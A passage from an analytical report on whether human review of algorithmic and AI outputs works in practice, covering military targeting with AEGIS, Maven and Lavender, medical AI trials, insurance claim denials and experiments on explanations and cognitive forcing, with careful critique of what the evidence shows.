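The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment that distinguishes friends from foes may be faulty.

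In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the AEGIS combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

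Kahn and colleagues use the two cases to argue that organisations can build in a bias towards the machine or towards people. The contrast is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it can't establish what that crew had learned. The two systems also faced different threats, and a few disasters can't show which approach leads to more mistakes. To compare them, we would need to know how many aircraft each service identified correctly under similar conditions.

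The manual also shows that distrust of equipment doesn't necessarily make people cautious about firing. The manual tells the crew to assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it doesn't return the correct friendly signal. A sailor who follows this rule doubts the equipment but still treats a missing signal as grounds for an attack.

### Fit with daily work

An output can also lose its influence because the system is inconvenient to use. British researchers tested an AI stethoscope that listens for signs of heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. They randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive the device or continue as usual. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let doctors who had the device decide when to use it.

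The numbers of practices and patients below come from Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*. The diagnoses come from Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, published by Imperial College London, whose researchers led the trial.

| | With the stethoscope | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Practices | 96 | 109 |
| Registered patients | 701,933 | 851,242 |
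| New heart failure diagnoses in 12 months | 1,342 | 1,984 |
| Diagnoses per 1,000 patients | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The device didn't significantly increase detection of heart failure. The crude rate was lower in the practices with the device, but Medcalf describes the two groups' rates as similar. Because the researchers randomised whole practices, differences between practices could easily produce such a gap.

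The researchers attributed the disappointing result mainly to many doctors not using the device consistently. Doctors examined 12,725 patients with it, less than 2% of those registered, although most registered patients would have had no symptoms to investigate. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, said that it added steps to routine care and didn't work well with electronic patient records.

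Patients examined with the device were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as patients examined without it. This doesn't prove that wider use would have doubled detection, because doctors chose which patients to examine with it and may have chosen those whose symptoms already worried them. The randomised comparison avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of giving practices the device rather than the effect of using it.

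Doctors may also have lost interest because of false alarms. After a blood test or scan, two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it. One correct flag in three can still justify a blood test, but each flag gave a busy doctor more work, usually for a patient who didn't have the condition. The published explanations emphasise extra steps and poor integration with records, and it isn't clear how much the false alarms contributed.

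The trial measured whether general practitioners used the tool at all, which most experiments on advice leave out. The X-ray experiment showed radiologists the AI's probabilities, whereas a general practitioner in the trial could choose not to use the stethoscope.

### Police, courts and radiologists at work

Researchers who spend months in a workplace can see how people avoid a system or change what goes into it. Albright cites ethnographies that found staff used algorithms differently from how institutions expected.

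*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin, combines fieldwork from a large urban police department and a mid-sized criminal court. In both, supporters of the algorithms presented them as more objective and efficient than human judgement. Police officers and legal professionals resisted them in similar ways, by stalling and obscuring data. Brayne and Christin conclude that people kept their discretion, but it moved to less visible parts of the organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable.

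Kentucky's questionnaire shows how this could happen even if nobody is trying to resist. A defendant got 2 points if he had no verified local address where he had lived for the past year. Suppose the other questions gave him 12 points. If the pretrial officer verified his address, he stayed at 12, and the judge heard "moderate risk" and a recommendation to release him without money bail. If the officer gave up after one unanswered phone call, he had 14 points, and the judge heard "high risk" and no recommendation. The court's records would show the judge's decision, but the officer's choice to stop after one call might not be recorded anywhere.

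Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). The departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess the age of children's bones. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement without giving reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. In one department, radiologists consistently took the results into account in their final judgements, and had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and didn't use the tools' results in their final decisions.

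All three departments were in one hospital, so differences between hospitals can't explain why they used AI differently. But their tools and tasks differed. Checking a possible tumour that a tool has marked on a scan isn't the same as checking a tool's estimate of a child's bone age. The study therefore can't show that the habit of questioning results would have had the same outcome in the other departments. Greater use of a tool also doesn't necessarily mean better diagnoses, since a radiologist may be right to disregard a poor tool.

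All of this would be hard to discover in an experiment. Experimenters usually decide what goes into the system, show everyone its output and ask for an answer, so participants can't adjust the inputs or work out a shared routine with colleagues. Fieldwork can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure, but people may behave differently when a researcher is watching, and the organisations that admit researchers may not be typical.

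Evidence from one police department, one court and one hospital can show that these things happen, but not how often they happen elsewhere. It does suggest what to look for in larger sets of records. If officers adjust their answers to obtain a lenient recommendation, for example, unusually many defendants should score just below the cut-off, but only after the recommendation is introduced.

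## What happens when outputs arrive faster than operators can check them?

Kentucky's judges had a few minutes on the phone for each defendant. A system that produces thousands of outputs can leave operators only seconds to check each one, and their skill and freedom to disagree then make little difference.

Suppose a proper check takes five minutes. Checking 1,000 outputs a day then takes about 10 eight-hour shifts, and checking 5,000 takes about 52. An institution that receives 5,000 outputs a day but has only ten checkers can cut each check to just under a minute, check 960 outputs properly and let the other 4,040 through, or stop checking. It could also hold back unchecked outputs, but it would lose the speed that it probably bought the system for.

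The best choice depends on how many errors a short check catches. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 outputs are wrong and a five-minute check finds 90% of errors. Five-minute checks of 960 randomly chosen outputs would catch about 17 errors. A one-minute check of every output would be better only if it found more than 17% of errors. If the staff could pick 960 outputs that contained half the errors, they would catch 45, but they would need some sign of which outputs were doubtful before checking them.

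Daily totals also understate the problem, because outputs can arrive in bursts. If all 5,000 arrived and needed answers within the same two hours, the ten checkers would have about 14 seconds for each. Extra time helps only if the checker has something to compare the output with. If she looks only at the record the system used, an error in that record will look correct no matter how long she studies it.

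### Dismissed medication alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about interactions, allergies, doses and duplicate drugs, and a doctor can usually dismiss a warning with a click or two. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts as they accumulate. In 2020, Tahmina Nasrin Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Prescribers overrode 46% to 96% of the alerts, and researchers who examined these overrides judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate.

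These ranges are so wide partly because alerts differ in quality. In a 2014 study of 157,483 alerts in outpatient care, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 53% of alerts and that about 53% of the overrides were appropriate. Prescribers therefore inappropriately dismissed about a quarter of all alerts. But 92% of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with 12% of overrides of alerts about patients' kidney function.

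A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of fatigue. A careful doctor and an exhausted one may both dismiss nearly every allergy alert and differ mainly in how they treat the kidney alerts. The useless alerts may still do harm, since a doctor who has correctly dismissed nine warnings in a row may dismiss the tenth out of habit.

### Insurance denials approved in bulk

A doctor who dismisses an alert keeps their own plan, but when the output is a decision waiting for a signature, the quickest response is to accept it. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. It compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures Cigna would pay for, and marked mismatches for denial. The company's doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal records, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two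 months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, doctors would take 100 hours to sign 300,000 claims. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 3,000 eight-hour shifts. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures aren't evidence that a doctor examined the claims.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX used simple sorting technology and not AI, that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review came after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. But a patient can still get the bill for a test they have already had. The better defence is that matching codes against a list needs no medical judgement, so a doctor would add little by reading the file. If so, the decision came from the list, and the company shouldn't present the doctor's signature as a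 medical review.

### The Maven Smart System

Military targeting has the same capacity problem, with much worse consequences when a check fails. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into its intelligence analysis. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, compares its current platform, the Maven Smart System, to Google Earth for war. She describes a map with dots that give coordinates, elevation and whether the thing on the ground is friendly. The data company Palantir built the interface. The AI helps staff sort data, choose targets and match each one with a weapon.

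The United States used the system in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and said it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson says this was "not exclusively down to AI".

The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterward, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The military strikes far fewer targets than the system can process. By the 32nd day of the war, the government claimed 11,000 strikes, an average of about 340 a day. No one outside the military knows how long staff spent on each target.

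Democracy Now! quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, as saying that planning about 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 people six months in the second Gulf War, whereas in Iran one person using the company's software did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. If taken literally, this means that each target went from needing between 6 and 13 days of one person's work to between two and five minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product and didn't explain which tasks he was counting, so the figures don't show how long anyone spent verifying a target. The time saved would not have reduced safety if it came from no longer copying data between programs, but it would have if some of it came from people no longer looking at the evidence.

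Fewer staff can also mean fewer chances to notice a mistake, because when many people handle parts of a file, one of them may spot an error even if checking isn't her job. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, before the war twenty people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq.

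Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but grew more confident in it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This resembles automation bias, but it is one man's experience, and the account doesn't show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If almost all of them were right, his growing confidence was reasonable, though he still wasn't checking the targets independently.

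The American military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. That can be true even if earlier checks have become cursory, because a commander who approves a list of targets depends on the people who prepared it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

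### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths.

The United States at first denied striking the area. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In mid-October the Pentagon still hadn't released its full report, though officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was ongoing. The known findings come from leaks, and the Pentagon has published no finding that Maven played a role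 in the strike.

The leaks broadly agree that the underlying error was an outdated entry in the main American intelligence database, which still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground there for years. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes preliminary findings that the officers who set the coordinates used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

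Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes them and calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials involved in the inquiry later told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed. According to Hindustan Times' summary of the Bloomberg report, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed.

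These accounts can all be true. People failed to update a record, and other people may then have assumed that the software would detect the problem. If so, they made an omission error by taking the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound. The software's maker says that the software wasn't meant to detect such problems. The New Indian Express points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school as a target by itself.

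It's hard to say whether slower targeting would have saved the school. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets, and also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but carried it into decisions at unprecedented speed and left fewer chances to verify it. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones. It's unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

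More time would therefore have helped only if someone had used it to check sources outside the database. A reviewer would also have had little reason to expect an error. If one record in 1,000 were this badly out of date, someone who checked 96 targets a shift would find such a record about once in ten shifts, and every other check would give them reason to trust the database.

### American strikes in Somalia and Syria

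According to Manson's reporting, Maven reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017, years before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced harm. The Intercept co-published a version under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which readers could easily take to mean that the AI caused the deaths.

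A comparison of harm before and after December 2017 can't establish this. The number of strikes that Maven aided is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare those strikes with the ones it didn't aid. Other things also changed around that time. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and American forces then carried out many more strikes there.

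Suppose 20 strikes killed 10 civilians before a system arrived, and 60 strikes killed 24 afterwards. Deaths more than doubled, while deaths per strike fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The rate might have fallen because the system made each strike safer, or because commanders picked easier targets. But if the extra strikes happened only because the system found more targets, the extra deaths are part of its effect, even though deaths per strike fell. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and how many would have gone ahead without it.

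Maven's backers hoped it would protect civilians, but the public record from Somalia contains no evidence that it did.

Shabibi also describes a 2019 American raid in Syria, where more is known about the system's role. Maven detected a vehicle that people monitoring the operation had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

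If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people in it weren't fighters. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, one of the companies working on Maven's algorithms, at one early stage reduced the categories to "people" and "vehicles" because finer ones were too difficult. She said the algorithms have improved since. A detection like this gives commanders something to investigate, and the faster they have to respond, the more likely they are to treat it as an identification.

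### Two accounts of Lavender

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters. Accounts differ on where its errors came from.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name flagged by an AI system before authorising a strike. They mainly confirmed that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

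Kahn and colleagues consider the account that checks of Lavender's outputs lasted seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement, which would make the error rate a policy choice. They make this point in a footnote and don't examine the dispute further.

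The remedy depends on which of the two explanations is correct. More reviewers could have reduced the errors if hurried checks were the problem. But if commanders had decided to accept a certain share of wrong names, reviewers who followed that policy would have passed those names however long they took.

A looser cut-off can also cause hurried checks. For example, a strict cut-off might produce 1,000 names, of which 5% are wrong, while a looser one produces 5,000, of which 15% are wrong. The number of wrong names rises from 50 to 750, and the same reviewers have a fifth of the time to check each name. A commander who loosens the cut-off without adding staff therefore weakens the checks too, even if the rules for checking stay the same.

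### An experiment with West Point cadets

Military secrecy makes this hard to study directly, so in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether its suggestion was right. They measured reliance on the AI in the five easier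 rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Didn't change their answer when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

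The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested rather than still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' reliance was better calibrated and suggest that their military and AI training may be the reason, though the experiment can't prove it.

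Part of the difference may come from skill at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, so some of what Kahn and colleagues count as automation bias may have been sensible. Their estimates adjust for practice scores, but five rounds measure ability only roughly.

The last row of the table, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the reported total of 516 doesn't fit this description. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice in all. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. If so, a cadet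 who was right from the start and kept her answer was counted as rejecting correct advice, and the 44% doesn't measure how often the cadets distrusted the AI.

The comparison has other limits. The public took the test three years before the cadets did, when most people had not yet used a chatbot. The cadets all attended one American academy, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag problems, but the test measured only commission errors, so it can't show whether cadets would notice a problem that the system had failed to flag.

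A survey like this can show how people respond to wrong advice when they have a few seconds to look and little at stake. The cadets earned a small amount of course credit whatever they answered. They had only ten aircraft to identify, no commander waiting for a list of targets, and no risk of being attacked if they were too slow. Kahn and colleagues also warn that standing procedures could direct personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, much as Patriot crews learned to trust their system. Good individual judgement might then make little difference.

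A more informative experiment would keep the share of wrong suggestions constant and vary how many arrive each hour. If cadets caught most errors at ten suggestions an hour but few at several hundred, their training wouldn't have made up for the lack of time.

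## Do explanations, uncertainty displays and other design changes help?

An institution that can't give its operators more time can try to help them use their time better. It can show them the reasons for an output or the system's confidence in it, make them think before they accept it, send them only the doubtful cases, or teach them what mistakes the system makes. Researchers have tested most of these ideas on volunteers recruited online, less often on professionals, and rarely in live use.

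### Explanations

An explanation shows the operator something about how the system reached its output, such as which words in a document or which part of an X-ray influenced it most. Designers hope that seeing a bad reason will help operators recognize a wrong output.

People in early studies made better decisions when they saw explanations, but the AI systems in those studies were much more accurate than the people, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In one study, people working alone could tell fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their results, whether or not they follow its reasons.

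Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and an AI did about equally well. Online volunteers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

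On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words behind its answer were right 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a 1-point gain in people's accuracy when it is right offsets a loss of about 5 points when it is wrong.

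The book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could spot most of these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from obvious mistakes to rely on the AI less. Poor explanations don't seem to have been the main problem, since highlights that one of the researchers picked by hand were not significantly more useful than the AI's.

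*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and estimated how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause. They judged two cases alone, three with a standard AI model and three with a deliberately biased model. About half also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

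| | Change in accuracy without heat maps (percentage points) | Change in accuracy with heat maps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps didn't significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heat maps could have prevented a good part of the harm or added to it. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on them to reduce the harm.

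Some of these heat maps should have been easy to reject. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces a heat map that marks a patient's bones rather than the lungs, because bone density is a sign of age. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heat map is for as well as what a particular one shows.

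Heat maps may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and a heat map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. One of these was a survey of 97 clinicians, who found heat maps easy to understand and trustworthy, but a survey can't show whether clinicians would catch an error.

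Some favourable results come from tests that couldn't have revealed any harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants received only correct advice. Accuracy would rise in such a study even if explanations only made people more willing to agree.

### Making answers cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can fail because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation saves them no effort, and they may as well accept the answer. Explanations should help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

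In one study, online volunteers had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") contained the same route but didn't help, presumably because following them on the maze took so much work. None of the 15 people shown a line that turned blue after it crossed a wall accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

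These results show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because people can check the AI's answer by seeing whether the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A heat map doesn't allow this kind of check. If it marks the lower left lung, the doctor still has to decide whether that area shows pneumonia, which was her original task.

Better explanations would therefore need to give professionals something they can check quickly. A drug recommendation could display the supporting sentence from the guideline next to the patient's kidney result. A citation alone is less useful, because the doctor has to find and read the source to check the answer. The 46 physicians in the study described earlier gave up correct answers more often when the model's wrong answer came with a citation.

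### Trust and responsibility

Explanations may affect the same operator in opposite ways. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Decision Support Systems, 2026) by asking 200 online volunteers whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

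People who found the AI more transparent changed more right answers to wrong ones overall (a total effect of +0.17 in the researchers' statistical model). They trusted the AI more and held it more responsible for the result, and both were associated with more wrong changes (an indirect effect of about +0.21 each). When the model held trust and responsibility constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer wrong changes (a direct effect of −0.26).

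The study suggests how explanations might cause over-reliance, but doesn't establish that they did. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so someone who had often followed the AI may have decided afterwards that it must be competent. The correlation between receiving explanations and making wrong changes was only 0.105, which chance could easily produce in a sample of 200.

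More information also takes more time to read. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians decided how to treat patients with sepsis. Displays that described several options without recommending one seemed to draw their attention away from the patient. One physician wrote that this detail could make doctors less efficient, because they would try to work out why the AI had made its decisions. Only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about a case, and five of them had seen a single recommended treatment. These comments are suggestive, but too few to show which display leads to better treatment.

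### Cognitive forcing

Explanations are supposed to make thinking easier, but some designs instead use cognitive forcing, which makes it harder for people to avoid thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), this method comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

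In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 online volunteers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and suggested replacements, with an explanation. The three designs required participants to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

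The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to remove, and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, but people who had no AI still did much better on them. It made no real difference to overall accuracy, and the averages imply that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing would therefore be more useful in jobs where following a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

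The three forcing versions didn't differ significantly. Participants rated them more complex than the ordinary version (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Participants who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust it less and be less keen to use it. An employer that chose software based on staff preferences might therefore reject the version that helped them catch more errors.

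Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who said they enjoy mental effort with the other participants. When the AI was wrong, the first group improved from 8% to 29% at finding the right ingredient, and the second improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%. The groups differed more on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. The first group improved from 2% to 11%, while the second group's rise from 3% to 6% wasn't significant. The conclusion that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort therefore depends on a task that nearly everyone did badly.

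Later results have been less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, Schlicker and colleagues found that judging first didn't make doctors and medical students more accurate. The type of error may explain the difference, because forcing people to think helps only if thinking is likely to lead them to the right answer. The AI in the meal experiment had overlooked an ingredient visible in the photograph, so anyone who looked carefully had a good chance of noticing. A doctor who is unsure what she heard may learn little from thinking longer, and if the AI then disagrees with her, she may doubt herself.

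Having people answer on their own first doesn't stop them from abandoning that answer either. All the participants in the car experiment answered first, and they still changed a right answer to a wrong one about once in 12 cars on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people who read X-rays also answered before they saw an AI's decision and heat map. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

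Hiding the output until the operator has judged also takes time. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier research in which people decided faster and felt more confident when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgement. A radiologist might accept the delay for a difficult scan, but an operator with 14 seconds for each output can't make two careful judgements. It's also unclear what would count as a first answer when the output is a page of text. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) adapts forcing to people who write with AI-generated text, because earlier work hadn't established whether it would help them.

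### Confidence figures

A confidence figure can help an operator find errors if it is lower when the system is wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI misjudged 8 of the 50 beer reviews, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 on which it was least confident. Someone with time to read only half the reviews could have found nearly all the errors by reading those 25.

These figures were useful partly because the researchers had adjusted them using a separate set of reviews. The model's original confidence scores were poorly calibrated, as is common with neural networks.

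The operator must also be able to outperform the system on the cases it is unsure about. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI correctly classified 18 of the 25 beer reviews it was least confident about, or 72%. A person who would get 80% of those right should generally keep her own answer when she disagrees with the AI, but a person who would get 60% right should accept the AI's. Showing people arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure made them agree with it less often on those cases, but didn't make them significantly more accurate overall. Some may have learned to doubt the AI without knowing the right answer.

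Everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so it's hard to say how much the confidence figure contributed to people's 89% accuracy. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one group saw a message giving the confidence level whenever the AI was unsure, and they did no better than people who saw only explanations. Both experiments used lay volunteers, who had little experience of what a particular confidence figure meant in practice.

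Like the phrase "I am sure" in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, a confidence figure that is unrelated to whether the answer is right can only make people rely more or less on all answers, right or wrong. If a hospital added "low confidence" to every output, its staff would accept fewer wrong outputs but also reject more right ones.

Even a usually informative confidence figure fails to warn users when the system gives a wrong answer a high probability. The biased pneumonia model gave older patients a high probability of pneumonia because of their age, so its output would have looked most certain in some of the cases where the clinicians most needed a warning.

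### Sending only some cases to a person

An institution can also use the system's uncertainty estimates to decide which cases to send to a person. Such selective referral can catch far more errors than checking outputs at random, as with the ten checkers in the previous section, but it needs a signal that shows which outputs are doubtful.

Disagreement between two programs is one possible sign of an error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about heart disease and uses another program to verify each claim in its answers. Experts checked 100 of the 14,274 claims the verifier had accepted. Of those that a second verifier disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those chosen at random. The errors, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline gave 170, were small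 but could matter to a patient.

The paper recommends that human reviewers concentrate on the disputed claims. This would make good use of their time but could miss most of the errors. The paper's percentages fit a sample of 11 disputed claims, of which 3 were wrong, and 89 others, of which 2 were wrong. If those were the two groups, the paper's estimate of 452 errors implies that only about 4% of accepted claims were disputed, and that the disputed claims contained about a third of the errors. The other 300 or so errors would be in claims that nobody reviewed. These estimates are very rough because the sample contained only five errors. The experts also knew they were looking for mistakes, so the check doesn't show how well an operator would do on an ordinary day.

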